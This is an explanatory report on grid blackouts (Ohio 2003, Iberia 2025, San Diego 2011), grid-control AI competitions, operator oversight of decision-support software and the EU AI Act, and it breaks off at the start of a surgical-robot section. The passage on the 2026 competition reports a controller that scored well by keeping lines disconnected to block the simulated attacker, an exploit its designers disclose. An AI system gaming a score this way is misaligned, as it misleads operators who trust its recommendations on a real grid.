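After the restart at 15:08, FirstEnergy's diagnostics showed all the expected processes running, but the alarm program was in an endless loop. A watchdog that only checked whether the program was running would have found nothing wrong. A better test is to send an artificial alarm through the whole system every minute and check that it comes out at the other end, with a horn sounding in the control room if two in a row fail to appear. With this test, FirstEnergy's operators could have known before 14:20 that the alarm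 system had failed, about three-quarters of an hour before Harding–Chamberlin failed.

NERC listed the lack of any way to detect an alarm failure first among the causes of the blackout. It told FirstEnergy, MISO and PJM to complete a set of corrections by 30 June 2004. A general requirement did not take effect until April 2018, when the standard TOP-010-1(i) began requiring network operators to have a monitor that notifies control-room staff if the alarm processor fails. The accompanying guidance gives watchdogs as an example and says that a stalled alarm processor should not also disable the monitor.

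Operators who know that their alarms have failed can assign someone to check the displays continuously, ask neighbours to watch their lines, and believe the people who phone them. They may also need to move to another system, but FirstEnergy had no backup control centre or backup monitoring. NERC (2017) petitioned the federal energy regulator to approve the current standard on backups, EOP-008-2, which requires backup functions that don't depend on the main control centre and allows up to two hours to bring them fully into use. In Ohio, the cascade began 112 minutes after the last alarm, so a backup could have met that limit and still come into use too late, which makes what the staff do during the changeover as important as the backup itself.

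Losing the controls is worse than losing the alarms. In December 2015, an attack on Ukrainian electricity companies left operators without their controls, and crews restored supply by hand.

### How often control systems still fail

Companies reported 521 losses of energy management functions to NERC between October 2013 and April 2019, or nearly eight a month. Reporting was voluntary, so the true number may be higher. The losses were not limited to alarms, and a company can lose part of its control system without any customer losing power. Such losses happen often enough that operators should expect to work through one.

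The industry was still working on the problem more than 20 years later. NERC's *Agenda* (2024) for a September 2024 technical committee meeting included approval of a reference document on the risks of losing these functions. Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026) lists "situational awareness challenges" among its key findings. In June 2026, NERC published a lesson on a "SCADA failover event", according to its *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026). SCADA is the part of the system that collects readings and sends commands, and a failover is a switch to backup equipment. In 2003, a failover moved FirstEnergy's stalled alarm program from one server to the next.

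## Spain and Portugal, 2025: automatic disconnection outruns the operators

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power, about half a minute after the first large group of generators disconnected. Spain's operators, unlike those in Ohio in 2003, knew their grid was disturbed and had been working for half an hour to steady it. Their measures worked but raised the voltage. When it rose further, power plants disconnected to protect their equipment, and each disconnection pushed the voltage higher.

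More than 50 million people lost power, for up to 16 hours in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up an expert panel to investigate, which published a factual report in October 2025 and a final report, with causes and recommendations, in March 2026. The panel's 49 members came from grid companies and regulators, including those of Spain and Portugal, but its two leaders came from companies in Austria and Hungary. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a press briefing on the findings, calls the event the first European blackout of its kind, driven by overvoltage.

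### Half an hour of manual work, then 90 seconds

Generators across continental Europe turn in step. A disturbance can make some speed up slightly while others slow down, so power flows back and forth along the lines between them. From 12:03 to 12:08, the Iberian grid oscillated 0.63 times a second because of unstable converters, the electronics that connect equipment such as solar plants to the grid. From 12:19 to 12:22, the continental grid oscillated more slowly, once every five seconds.

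Spanish and French operators followed an agreed protocol to cut Spain's exports and reconnect lines inside the country, and the oscillations died down. Operators also changed the control of direct-current links, according to *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025). But extra lines and lighter loading both raise voltage. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that lower voltage, because the voltage had dipped at times during the oscillations. By 12:32 the voltage on the main 400-kilovolt (kV) network had settled below 420 kV, the upper limit used in most of Europe.

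| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise; over the next 48 seconds, large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of wind and solar generation |
| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lose 727 MW of solar generation |
| 12:33:17–18 | Another 928 MW of wind and solar generation disconnects in several provinces |
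| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and frequency drops |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects, and the system collapses |

The three large losses came to 2,010 MW, about 8 per cent of the 25,638 MW of demand that Digital Substation says Spain then lost. In the minute before the Granada trip, 208 MW of small wind and solar generation had already reduced output or disconnected. Net demand on local networks had also risen by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar panels switched off automatically. Months later, the factual report still could not explain the two trips near Badajoz, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*.

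### Why each disconnection raised the voltage

In an alternating-current grid, some power flows back and forth in every cycle without doing any work. Engineers call this reactive power and measure it in megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr). Supplying reactive power raises the local voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Generators can do either. When voltage is high, many generators absorb reactive power, so when they disconnect, the grid loses that absorption as well as their output.

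A simple formula gives the approximate size of the rise:

voltage rise ≈ reactance × reactive power ÷ voltage

Reactance is the opposition of lines and transformers to changes in current. With reactance in ohms, reactive power in MVAr and voltage in kV, the result is in kV. Remote places with few lines have a high reactance to the rest of the grid, so their voltage changes more.

Just before the Granada transformer tripped, the plants behind it were absorbing 165 MVAr and the 400 kV network was at 417.9 kV. The example below starts from those two figures, rounded, and its other values are invented. All three plants connect to the wider grid through a shared reactance of 20 ohms. Plant B disconnects above 425 kV and plant C above 435 kV.

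| Plant that disconnects | Absorption lost | Calculation | New voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 165 MVAr | 418 + (20 × 165 ÷ 418) | 425.9 kV |
| B | 200 MVAr | 425.9 + (20 × 200 ÷ 425.9) | 435.3 kV |
| C | 250 MVAr | 435.3 + (20 × 250 ÷ 435.3) | 446.8 kV |

A reactor absorbing 150 MVAr would lower the voltage by about 7 kV. If an operator connected it before plant B tripped, the voltage would return to about 419 kV and the cascade would stop. Connecting it after plant C tripped would leave the voltage at about 440 kV. The real grid was more complicated, because reactance varies by location and other generators resist voltage changes, but the chain of events was the same.

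Most Spanish wind and solar plants also operated at a fixed power factor, which kept their reactive power in a constant ratio to their output. When a plant reduced its output, it absorbed less reactive power, regardless of the voltage. Albustami and Taha estimate that the 500 MW reduction after 12:32 removed about 100 MVAr of absorption before any large plant had tripped.

Spain's rules left little margin for such a rise. They allowed the 400 kV network to reach 435 kV at times, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Many plants had protection settings that didn't meet the requirements or suit the grid's needs, and some disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief peak to pass.

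The first large trip happened while the main network was still below 420 kV. According to EPRI, an American electricity research institute, fast changes on the 400 kV side led to overvoltage on the 220 kV side, where protection disconnected generators. Control rooms usually monitor the transmission voltage, so an operator could have seen an acceptable reading while a plant's own protection was disconnecting it for overvoltage.

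### Why shedding load didn't help

Britain's automatic scheme worked in 2019 because the grid was short of generation, so cutting demand helped restore the balance and the frequency. The schemes in Spain and Portugal also responded to low frequency, and the panel found that they worked as designed. But frequency fell only after the overvoltage had disconnected a large amount of generation.

Disconnecting customers can even raise the voltage, because it reduces the current in high-voltage lines. An energised line supplies a nearly constant amount of reactive power and absorbs an amount proportional to the square of its current. Halving the current therefore cuts the absorption to a quarter, and the surplus reactive power raises the voltage. Disconnecting customers can also switch off rooftop solar panels on the same local lines, which removes generation that the grid needs.

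Greater reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia, the resistance of heavy spinning generators to a change in speed, would not have saved the system. In the panel's simulations, the Spanish and Portuguese grids still fell out of step with the rest of Europe when inertia was higher.

### Which voltage controls were automatic

| Control | How it worked | On the day |
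|---|---|---|
| Shunt reactors and capacitors | Operators switched them by hand | About 58 per cent of reactor capacity was in use at 12:32 |
| Conventional power stations | Automatic, following set requirements | Several large units often missed the required reactive output |
| Most wind and solar plants | Automatic, in a fixed ratio to output | No response to voltage |
| Plant overvoltage protection | Automatic, set by each owner | Disconnected plants and removed absorption |
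| Load shedding | Automatic, at low frequency | Came too late and could not reduce the voltage |

The rules required conventional stations to match their reactive output to its reference value at least 75 per cent of the time. They did not specify how quickly a station should respond to a change, and set no penalty for falling short. A station could therefore comply and still contribute little at a critical moment. In several cases, the settings appeared to be the manufacturer's defaults.

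Operators could connect reactors, but they had to decide on each one separately, and they could not make a solar plant respond to voltage while it ran in fixed mode. They also could not cancel the plants' protection, which acted on measurements taken inside each plant and used settings the owners had chosen in advance.

### A minute to decide, then a second

To connect a reactor by hand, an operator has to notice the voltage rise, judge that it will continue, choose a reactor close enough to help, send the command and check the result. Reactors connected earlier in the day had helped hold the voltage until 12:32. The panel concluded that the remaining ones could not be connected in time.

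An operator who recognised the danger as soon as the voltage began to rise had 57 seconds until the Granada trip. The losses near Badajoz followed 19 seconds later, and the next plants disconnected about a second after that. *The Race between Protection and Control* (Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha, 2026) assumes in its simulations that switching in a reactor by hand takes 30 seconds, a figure not measured from Spanish operators. At that speed, one reactor could have been connected before the Granada trip if somebody had started almost at once. A reactor started after that trip could not have been connected before the Badajoz losses. According to the final report, manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds.

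Even the official system for classifying incidents is designed around slower events. Investigators count a voltage violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. The voltage in Spain stayed above 1.1 times its nominal value for 16 seconds, according to the section of the final report reproduced by gruizlegal (2026) in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)*. The overvoltage that caused the blackout in both countries was therefore too short to count as a violation.

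Control-room software might not have given an earlier warning. EPRI says that tools for testing the grid against possible failures typically run every five or ten minutes, or when an event triggers them. Albustami and colleagues write that none of the usual tools compares the speed of the available controls with the delays of the plants' relays.

In one of their simulations, on a small standard grid, the loss of a customer's load immediately pushed the voltage at a plant over the limit set on its overvoltage relay. Such a relay often starts a timer when the voltage passes the limit and disconnects the plant only if the voltage stays high. This one allowed 0.16 seconds. Without any response, the plant tripped and nine more followed. When plants on the grid automatically absorbed another 48 MVAr of reactive power in total, the voltage fell in time to reset the relay with 0.028 seconds to spare,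 and no plant tripped.

The simulated plants could change their reactive power in a tenth of a second, and a STATCOM, an electronic device built for the purpose, began to act in a fiftieth of a second. These results are encouraging but depend on the settings. The simulated relays reset as soon as the voltage fell back below the tripping limit, whereas a real relay may need it to fall further. A gap of only 2 per cent between the tripping and reset voltages could change the reserve required as much as the relay's delay did. If a relay trips faster than any control can respond, only action before the disturbance will help, such as asking the owner to lengthen the delay.

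People therefore had their best chance to prevent the blackout earlier, when they could have scheduled more plants that control voltage, kept more reactive power in reserve, or corrected the protection settings. EPRI notes that the number of voltage-controlling units scheduled for 28 April was the lowest recorded in 2025, and that nobody had replaced a generator declared unavailable the night before.

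### Three accounts of who was responsible

Red Eléctrica, which operates Spain's transmission grid, blamed generators for not providing the control required of them. In its June 2025 report, the company said its own reactors and capacitors worked correctly, but that static equipment cannot make up for missing dynamic control (Red Eléctrica, 2025). It considered the plants scheduled for that day sufficient, assuming all of them met the technical rules. It added that it does not determine the generation mix, because plants submit their offers freely to the market.

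The Spanish government's committee reported the same week. According to the trade publication Enlit, it ruled out a cyberattack and named three main elements: too little capacity to control voltage, oscillations that made the voltage harder to stabilise, and "apparently improper" disconnections of power plants. The first concerns system planning and the last concerns the plant owners. Giorgi (2025), in *Spanish government identifies critical failures in the 28-A blackout*, read the report as pointing to Red Eléctrica, whose planning it criticised.

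The generating companies put more weight on the grid and its rules. Endesa, one of Spain's large electricity companies, calls for keeping to Europe's 420 kV limit, installing reactors and STATCOMs at critical points, and letting renewable plants control voltage. Renewable energy associations said in a statement published by Strategic Energy that the law had not allowed their plants to help control voltage. But EPRI (2025) reports that Spain had required plants to be able to control voltage for many years and had not used that capability. Both accounts can be true, since a plant may have the necessary equipment but be under orders to run at a fixed power factor.

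The expert panel declined to assign legal liability, but it found shortcomings on all sides. Red Eléctrica is right that reactors switched by hand could not have stopped the final seconds of the cascade. But saying that the equipment worked correctly doesn't explain why 42 per cent of the reactor capacity was not in use when the voltage began to rise. The conventional generators' poor performance and the faulty protection settings support Red Eléctrica's complaint. According to pv magazine, the panel also found that operators had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the system needed and what generators supplied. Without that information, they could not easily correct a shortfall.

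### What the panel recommended and what changed

The panel recommended automatic control of shunt reactors and wanted generators to respond to voltage wherever possible instead of keeping a fixed power factor. It also wanted Spain to keep strictly to the 380–420 kV range, which would leave more room between normal operation and disconnection. Grid companies should check plants' protection settings and investigate unexpected trips even when they do no harm, because a wrong setting may go unnoticed until a crisis.

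The panel also recommended that grid companies monitor the available reactive power in real time, keep enough fast-acting reserve for sudden changes, and use suitable alarm settings. Defence plans should respond to rapid voltage changes as well as to low frequency, and load-shedding schemes should avoid disconnecting useful solar generation. The panel asked grid companies and generators to practise together.

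Switching the reactors automatically would remove the delay in deciding and sending commands, which might have helped in the first minute of the rise. It would probably not be enough for the last second or two, which require generators and electronic devices that respond continuously. The controller would also need careful settings. On 28 April the voltage dipped during the oscillations, and a controller that disconnected reactors at each dip could have left the system in the same position as the operators did.

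Spain began to change its rules before the panel had reported. On 12 June 2025, it revised Operating Procedure 7.4 so that renewable plants could contribute to voltage control. According to EPRI's slides from that month, the grid operator planned to start using this capability in the last quarter of the year. But in October, Strategic Energy (2025) reported that Spain had repealed a separate package of "anti-blackout" rules, a decision the solar association UNEF regretted.

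The danger remained in October 2025. Brussels Signal's *Spain at urgent risk of new blackout, grid operator warns* (2025) reports that the government had relied more on gas-fired plants to steady the grid since the blackout, but Red Eléctrica still warned of abrupt voltage changes over the previous two weeks. The operator asked the regulator for urgent, temporary changes to several procedures. pv magazine reports that Red Eléctrica blamed sudden changes in renewable plants' schedules and the response time of the plants that were supposed to control voltage. Voltage remained within the legal limits.

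The recommendations of March 2026 are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to check whether anyone follows them. The panel called for automatic reactors eleven months after the blackout, so the revision of Procedure 7.4 had not settled the matter. Some changes for generators also depend on European connection rules, which the European Commission was still revising at the time of ENTSO-E's *41st Grid Connection European Stakeholder Committee minutes*. In 2026, Albustami and colleagues wrote that control rooms still had no tool to calculate how much fast voltage control they needed.

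### San Diego, 2011: eleven minutes and several automatic schemes

Albustami and colleagues propose an automatic remedial action scheme, which detects a particular event, such as a breaker opening, and carries out a response chosen in advance. Grids have used such schemes for decades. They are fast enough for an event like the one in Spain, but the planned response can go wrong when the rest of the grid is not in the state the designers expected, as happened in a blackout in the American south-west.

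On the afternoon of 8 September 2011, a technician in Arizona missed a step while switching equipment at a substation, and a 500 kV line carrying power towards San Diego disconnected. The grid should have withstood the loss of that line, but other equipment failed over the next eleven minutes, leaving about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, California and Mexico without power. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and NERC investigated and published *Arizona-Southern California Outages on September 8, 2011* the following year.

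When the line disconnected, its power moved to smaller lines and transformers belonging to other companies. Some of the transformers overloaded and tripped in less than a minute. The Arizona operators expected to restore the line quickly, but the electrical angle between its two ends had become too large to reconnect it safely. Reducing that angle would have required several companies to coordinate changes in power station output, and each had a limited view of its neighbours' networks.

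Late in the sequence, one automatic scheme shut down generators that were supplying the San Diego side, to relieve a single line. This protected the line, but San Diego then needed more power from the north, along its only remaining major route. Another scheme, at the San Onofre nuclear plant, measured a very high current on that route and separated San Diego from the grid to the north. Without enough generation of its own, the city lost all power. The nuclear plant's two reactors also shut down.

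The San Diego operators had eleven minutes to redirect power or deliberately disconnect some customers, time that operators in Spain did not have once the first large plant had tripped. They could have used that time better if they had seen the whole region and known when the schemes would act. The investigators found that the companies had not adequately studied how these schemes would affect the wider grid, and recommended that the companies review them regularly.

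## Learned software that advises or acts for grid operators

The automatic schemes that contributed to the San Diego blackout carried out responses that engineers had chosen in advance. Researchers have since built software that chooses a response based on the current state of the whole network, usually in less than a second. Some of this software was trained on simulated grids. If the software only recommends actions, a human operator has to judge each one, which takes much longer.

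The French grid operator RTE began "Learning to Run a Power Network", a series of competitions for this kind of software. The competitions are a useful test case because the organisers published the rules and the results, including the failures.

### What the agent controls

Each competitor submits an agent, a program that operates a simulated grid in five-minute steps, often for a simulated week. At every step, the agent receives the power flow on each line, each generator's output, each customer group's demand, and a list of lines out of service. It can simulate the effect of an action before taking it, but it gets no warning of which line will fail next.

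The most important reading is a line's loading, which is its current divided by the maximum it can carry without overheating. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) explains that a value close to 1 means the line is near its limit. Under the 2021 rules, a line that stayed overloaded for about 15 minutes disconnected, which pushed its power onto other lines. The run failed as soon as any customers lost supply.

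An agent can change the output of generators, which costs money, or switch equipment, which costs almost nothing. Each simulated substation has two busbars, which are metal bars that connect lines, generators and customers. Moving a connection from one bar to the other changes the path the power takes. Suppose two lines can each carry 100 MW, but one is carrying 110 MW and the other 60 MW. Moving one generator's connection might change the flows to 90 and 80 MW, removing the overload without reducing any generator's output.

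The number of possible arrangements makes grid control difficult. According to *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a substation with N connections has up to 2^N arrangements, so six connections give up to 64 and twelve give up to 4,096. The 2021 network was only a third of a standard test grid but had more than 70,000 possible switching actions. Under the rules, an agent could rearrange one substation per step and had to wait about 15 minutes before acting on the same equipment again.

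The organisers also added an opponent, a program that disconnected one line about once a day for two to eight hours. It disconnected heavily loaded lines more often, because those are more likely to fail in practice.

### Training and scoring

Many competitors used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts itself to favor actions that earn higher rewards. The reward might be one point for each step without a blackout, minus the cost of changing generator output. Competitors could design their own rewards, according to *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021). A program trained on many simulated weeks can choose actions quickly because it has done most of the calculation in advance.

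*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes a more elaborate method, adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero. At each step, the program searches a tree of possible actions and their simulated results and picks the best branch. It then uses these choices to train a neural network, which guides the next search towards promising actions.

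The winner of the first competition, in 2019, combined reinforcement learning with imitation of examples on a network of 20 lines, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022). The 2020 edition used 59 lines, and the 2026 edition used 186.

### A limited number of warnings

The 2021 competition required each agent to warn a human operator when it was likely to fail. In *Learning to run a power network with trust*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) did not expect fully autonomous agents in control rooms any time soon. They wanted an assistant that would signal when the operator should take over, so that nobody had to watch it constantly.

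An agent that warned all the time would never miss a failure but would be useless, so the organisers gave each agent an attention budget of at most 3. Each warning used 1, and an agent could send one only if it had enough budget left. The budget recovered at 1.5 a day, or 0.0625 an hour. In this invented example, an agent starts the day with a full budget.

| Time | Event | Budget before | Budget after |
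|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | First warning | 3 | 2 |
| 10:00 | Second warning | 2.125 | 1.125 |
| 12:00 | Third warning | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 18:00 | The grid fails | 0.625 | – |

The agent can't send another warning until midnight, when the budget is back to 1. If it had not sent the warning at noon, it could have sent one at 17:25, 35 minutes before the failure.

A warning counted only if it came more than 10 minutes but no more than an hour before the failure. The organisers considered 35 minutes ideal because it would give the operator time to study the problem. The agent also had to say which of three regions the trouble would start in, and it lost a third of its points if it named the wrong one. It earned 100 points for a week without failure and lost 200 for a failure without a valid warning. Warnings made up 30 per cent of the final score and the cost of operating the grid the other 70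 per cent.

The published formula reduces the points for a warning in proportion to its distance from 35 minutes, but the scores in the results table fit a penalty based on the square of that distance. Under the squared penalty, a warning 45 minutes ahead earns 84 points for the right region and 56 for the wrong one, compared with 60 and 40 under the published formula.

### How well the agents predicted their own failures

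The competition attracted 100 participants. The two best agents each kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 test weeks. The winner gave a valid warning in five of its eight failures, and the runner-up in four of its eight. Judging from the scores, only one of these nine warnings named the right region.

The winner planned up to four steps ahead and warned only if it found no sequence of actions that would clear an overload. The runner-up reacted to overloads more readily, sending 0.78 warnings a day compared with the winner's 0.63. For 10 per cent of the time, its remaining allowance was too small for another warning. In one January week, it sent the last warning its allowance permitted 75 minutes before it failed, too early to count. In all the other failures they missed, the agents sent their last warning only ten minutes ahead, too late to count. This often happened right after the opponent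 had disconnected a high-voltage line.

A follow-up experiment by Marot and colleagues suggests that giving valid warnings gets harder as agents improve. They attached a simple warning rule to two agents and ran each through 24 monthly scenarios, but neither agent completed any of them. The rule gave a valid warning in 14 scenarios for an agent that did nothing and in 10 for an agent that took skilled corrective action. A better rule raised these figures to 21 and 13. If an agent does nothing, an overload while a line is out of service almost always leads to failure. A skilled agent solves many such problems, so the same signs often produce false warnings, which use up the warning budget. Its remaining failures also have less obvious causes. An operator would therefore have to take over the hardest cases with the least warning, which parallels Bainbridge's point about reliable automation.

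No human operators took part in the competition. The attention budget was a set of numbers, and no one could step in after a warning to change the outcome. The results therefore show how well the agents could predict their own failures, but not whether an operator with 35 minutes' notice would have prevented a blackout.

### A high score without learning

One of the five top-ranked entries on the 2026 evaluation leaderboard used no learned decision rule. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that produces candidate actions with conventional optimisation, simulates each one ten minutes ahead and picks the best. The controller completed 189 of 208 final test scenarios, and 99 per cent of its decisions took less than 0.77 seconds.

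Its designers also tried adding learned components. One did no better than a hand-written ranking of actions, and another, which chose actions directly, did worse after training than before. The designers caution that this applies to the models they tested and not to learning in general. The results still weaken the case for accepting a learned agent's advice unchecked, because a method with explicit steps, which engineers can inspect, may do as well.

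The same entry shows how a high score can mislead. Under the 2026 rules, the opponent could not attack a region if one of its vulnerable lines was already out of service, so the controller kept one such line disconnected in each of the three regions. In 764 practice runs, it faced 62 attacks and completed 706 runs with this trick, compared with 2,378 attacks and 679 completed runs without it. On a real grid, a storm can hit a region where a line is already out, and leaving a line open removes a spare path for the power. Krame Kadurha and colleagues disclose the trick and its limits. An operator who saw only the recommendation to open the line could not tell that it made sense only in the competition.

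### Recommending several plans

Other developers leave the decision to people. The assistant in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) searches for switching actions when the grid becomes unsafe, checks whether the resulting grid could withstand the loss of another line, and gives the operator a list to choose from. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* adds a setting that lets the operator favor switching over changes in generation, or the reverse.

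TenneT, the Dutch grid operator, already uses a tool of this kind, GridOptions, in a control room. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, by Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, calls it the first AI-based decision support in a transmission control room. GridOptions uses optimisation rather than trial-and-error learning, so it counts as AI only in a broad sense. It predicts which lines will be overloaded up to 24 hours ahead and offers several switching plans, with evidence for and against each.

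An operator first looks at an hour-by-hour forecast of what will happen under the default plan, including which lines will be overloaded. The operator then opens the alternatives, compares their effects and checks a drawing of the substation to see which switches to move. People carry out the plan themselves. Because the operator sees the problem before the proposed solutions, it is easier to notice a plan that doesn't fit.

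Developers are also trying to find out why operators reject plans. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed proposed layouts to operators and asked whether they would use them and, if not, why. They turned the answers into rules for the software. In *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) balance the worst loading after any single failure against other criteria, including the number of switching actions. A plan that clears an overload with two actions may be preferable to one that does slightly better with nine, because each action takes work and can go wrong.

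So far, language models in this field mainly assist with grid studies. In *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, Picault and Goubet (2026) propose agents that operate several simulation programs for engineers and trainees. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) reviews systems in which a language model interprets the request and established grid software does the calculations. One of these systems tests its actions in an isolated copy and can undo them, while another only advises human dispatchers.

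### What is in use in 2026

| Use | Examples | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting and inspection | Predicting demand, weather and outages; checking drone images for overgrown trees | In routine use |
| Planning and study tools | Finding capacity for large new customers; language-model agents that run simulations | Some in use, many experimental |
| Recommendations to operators | GridOptions at TenneT; assistants that use reinforcement learning | First tools in use, most still research |
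| Direct control by learned software | Competition agents | Demonstrated on simulated grids |

Conventional automation already controls much of the grid directly, but engineers set its rules. Some companies may be using learned controllers without disclosing it, so the last row covers only public evidence.

The companies' own statements mostly concern the first two rows. Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, told Utility Dive for *AI in the Power Sector* that it uses AI to improve customer service, find equipment problems early, and strengthen inspections and mapping. It did not mention switching or dispatch. Researchers at RTE had wider ambitions, and in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) argued that operators were getting too much information from too many applications and that the existing approach could not keep up.

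Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy's AI programme, the Genesis Mission, funds software to manage grid operations, speed up studies for new connections and support operators in real time. This funding doesn't mean that control rooms are using the software.

New York may soon have a better record of how utilities actually use AI. On 17 September 2026, its Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days and disclose their policies for it. The audit, as Utility Dive calls it, begins with the companies' own reports, and the commission will then judge whether their procedures are adequate. Its definition of AI covers predictions, recommendations and decisions, so the lists should include everything from demand forecasts to programs that operate equipment. Lists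 that separate these three categories would show how much authority each system has.

### Do operators catch bad advice?

In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who use it. Each worked through eleven small tasks in the control room. Nobody failed a task, and four needed no help. Trust averaged 69 out of 100, and the operators were neutral about relying on AI. Only three rated their workload. They found it minimal, but the researchers had picked two of the three for their good results.

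These are good results for usability, although TenneT staff were among those testing the company's own tool. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that the test included only good plans, and they suggest testing whether operators can detect and correct a poor one. They also expect that high workload or stress might change the results.

Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026) surveyed grid operators in the Nordic countries for *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*. The operators considered automation essential because a more volatile grid needs more active balancing, but they worried about its reliability, about stress and about the skills they would need. Some were hesitant because of bad experiences with outdated systems and too many tools. Only 15 people answered, so the survey doesn't show how common these worries are.

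A direct test would mix bad recommendations with good ones and record which ones operators accept. The nearest examples come from medicine. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), 35 participants judged twelve emergency cases, nine of them with simulated AI support. Six of the cases came with two recommendations each, and three of those twelve recommendations were deliberately wrong. A comparable grid test could include a plan that clears the overload shown on the screen but leaves the network unable to withstand the next line failure.

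*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found an automation bias rate of about 7 per cent, counting errors that were unlikely to have occurred without the software's advice. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, though there may have been too few to detect a difference. It did appear to make them more severe. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The evidence was weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs.

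Experienced grid operators may therefore do better than the volunteers in many experiments. But they may need to run a new simulation to see what is wrong with a plan, whereas a pathologist can look at the slide again. Experiments with nuclear crews don't resolve the question either, because they mainly tested how crews cope when automation fails, and software can produce a bad plan while appearing to work.

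### What European law will require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its output and stop the system safely. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

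Under the EU AI Act, grid software is high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in the supply of electricity. The Act's preamble describes such components as directly protecting the infrastructure, or people and property. This definition would probably cover a learned controller that disconnects equipment to prevent a cascading outage, but normally not a program that forecasts the next day's electricity demand for traders. Recommendation tools are harder to classify because one tool may both save money and prevent dangerous overloads.

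The Act also exempts narrow procedural tasks and some uses that people review, according to FinTech Global's *Brussels delays high-risk AI rules, not the rulebook itself*. The exempt work is limited, such as improving something a person has already finished. A tool that proposes a new switching plan does more than that, so adding an approval button would not clearly exempt it.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Leaseurope, a trade association, an amendment adopted in June 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The December 2027 date applies to grid software classified by its use. The duties generally cover systems already in service by then only if their design later changes significantly, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* says the cut-off for existing systems has moved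 with the deadline. A control room could therefore use an older tool for years without Article 14 applying to that tool.

### Approving a plan without time to check it

Like the NRC's guidance on handovers, Article 14 does not specify how much time a person needs. The 2021 competition gives a rough idea. Its designers thought an operator should have 35 minutes to study a problem, and they considered a warning in the last 10 minutes too late to be useful. In the competition, an overloaded line disconnected after about 15 minutes. If software waits for an overload before recommending an action, the operator has less than half the ideal time and needs part of it to carry out the action. These numbers are assumptions by people who know grid operation, and nobody measured them in a control room.

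Operators using GridOptions usually have hours to decide. They can run their own simulation, ask a colleague or choose another plan, so their approval is a real decision. In the last seconds of the Spanish collapse, an operator would not have had time to read a recommendation, so requiring approval would only have delayed the response.

The hard cases are those in between, where an operator has time to approve the software's advice but not to check it. In the 2026 practice runs, the full controller completed 706 of 764 scenarios and doing nothing completed 152, so an operator who distrusts the advice but has no other plan would take a large risk by refusing it. Offering several plans helps, provided they differ enough that one mistake in the software doesn't spoil them all.

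Designers also have to decide what the software does if the operator doesn't answer. Waiting lets the overload continue, but if the software acts after a time limit, the operator may not have finished checking the action before the chance to veto it runs out. For actions that can't wait, people can exercise their authority in advance, as British engineers did with the relays of 2019, by deciding which equipment the software may operate, under what conditions, and when it must stop.

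Before relying on operators to approve software's plans, grid companies could test whether they catch the bad ones. They could give operators a mix of good and bad plans on a simulator, with the time and workload of a real shift, and count how many of each they approve. If operators approve bad plans about as often as good ones, requiring their approval makes them responsible for the result without giving them control over it.

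## Teleoperated surgical robots: when the arms stop following the surgeon

A da Vinci surgical robot normally moves its instruments only as the surgeon's hands direct. Other surgical robots limit the surgeon's movements or carry out part of an operation themselves. The da Vinci's American manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical, reported more than 3.1 million procedures with it in 2025, according to MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices*. The da Vinci's most important automatic action is to stop when its control system detects a serious fault. The system holds the arms still, and the surgeon loses control of instruments that are still inside the patient.

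### From the hand to the instrument

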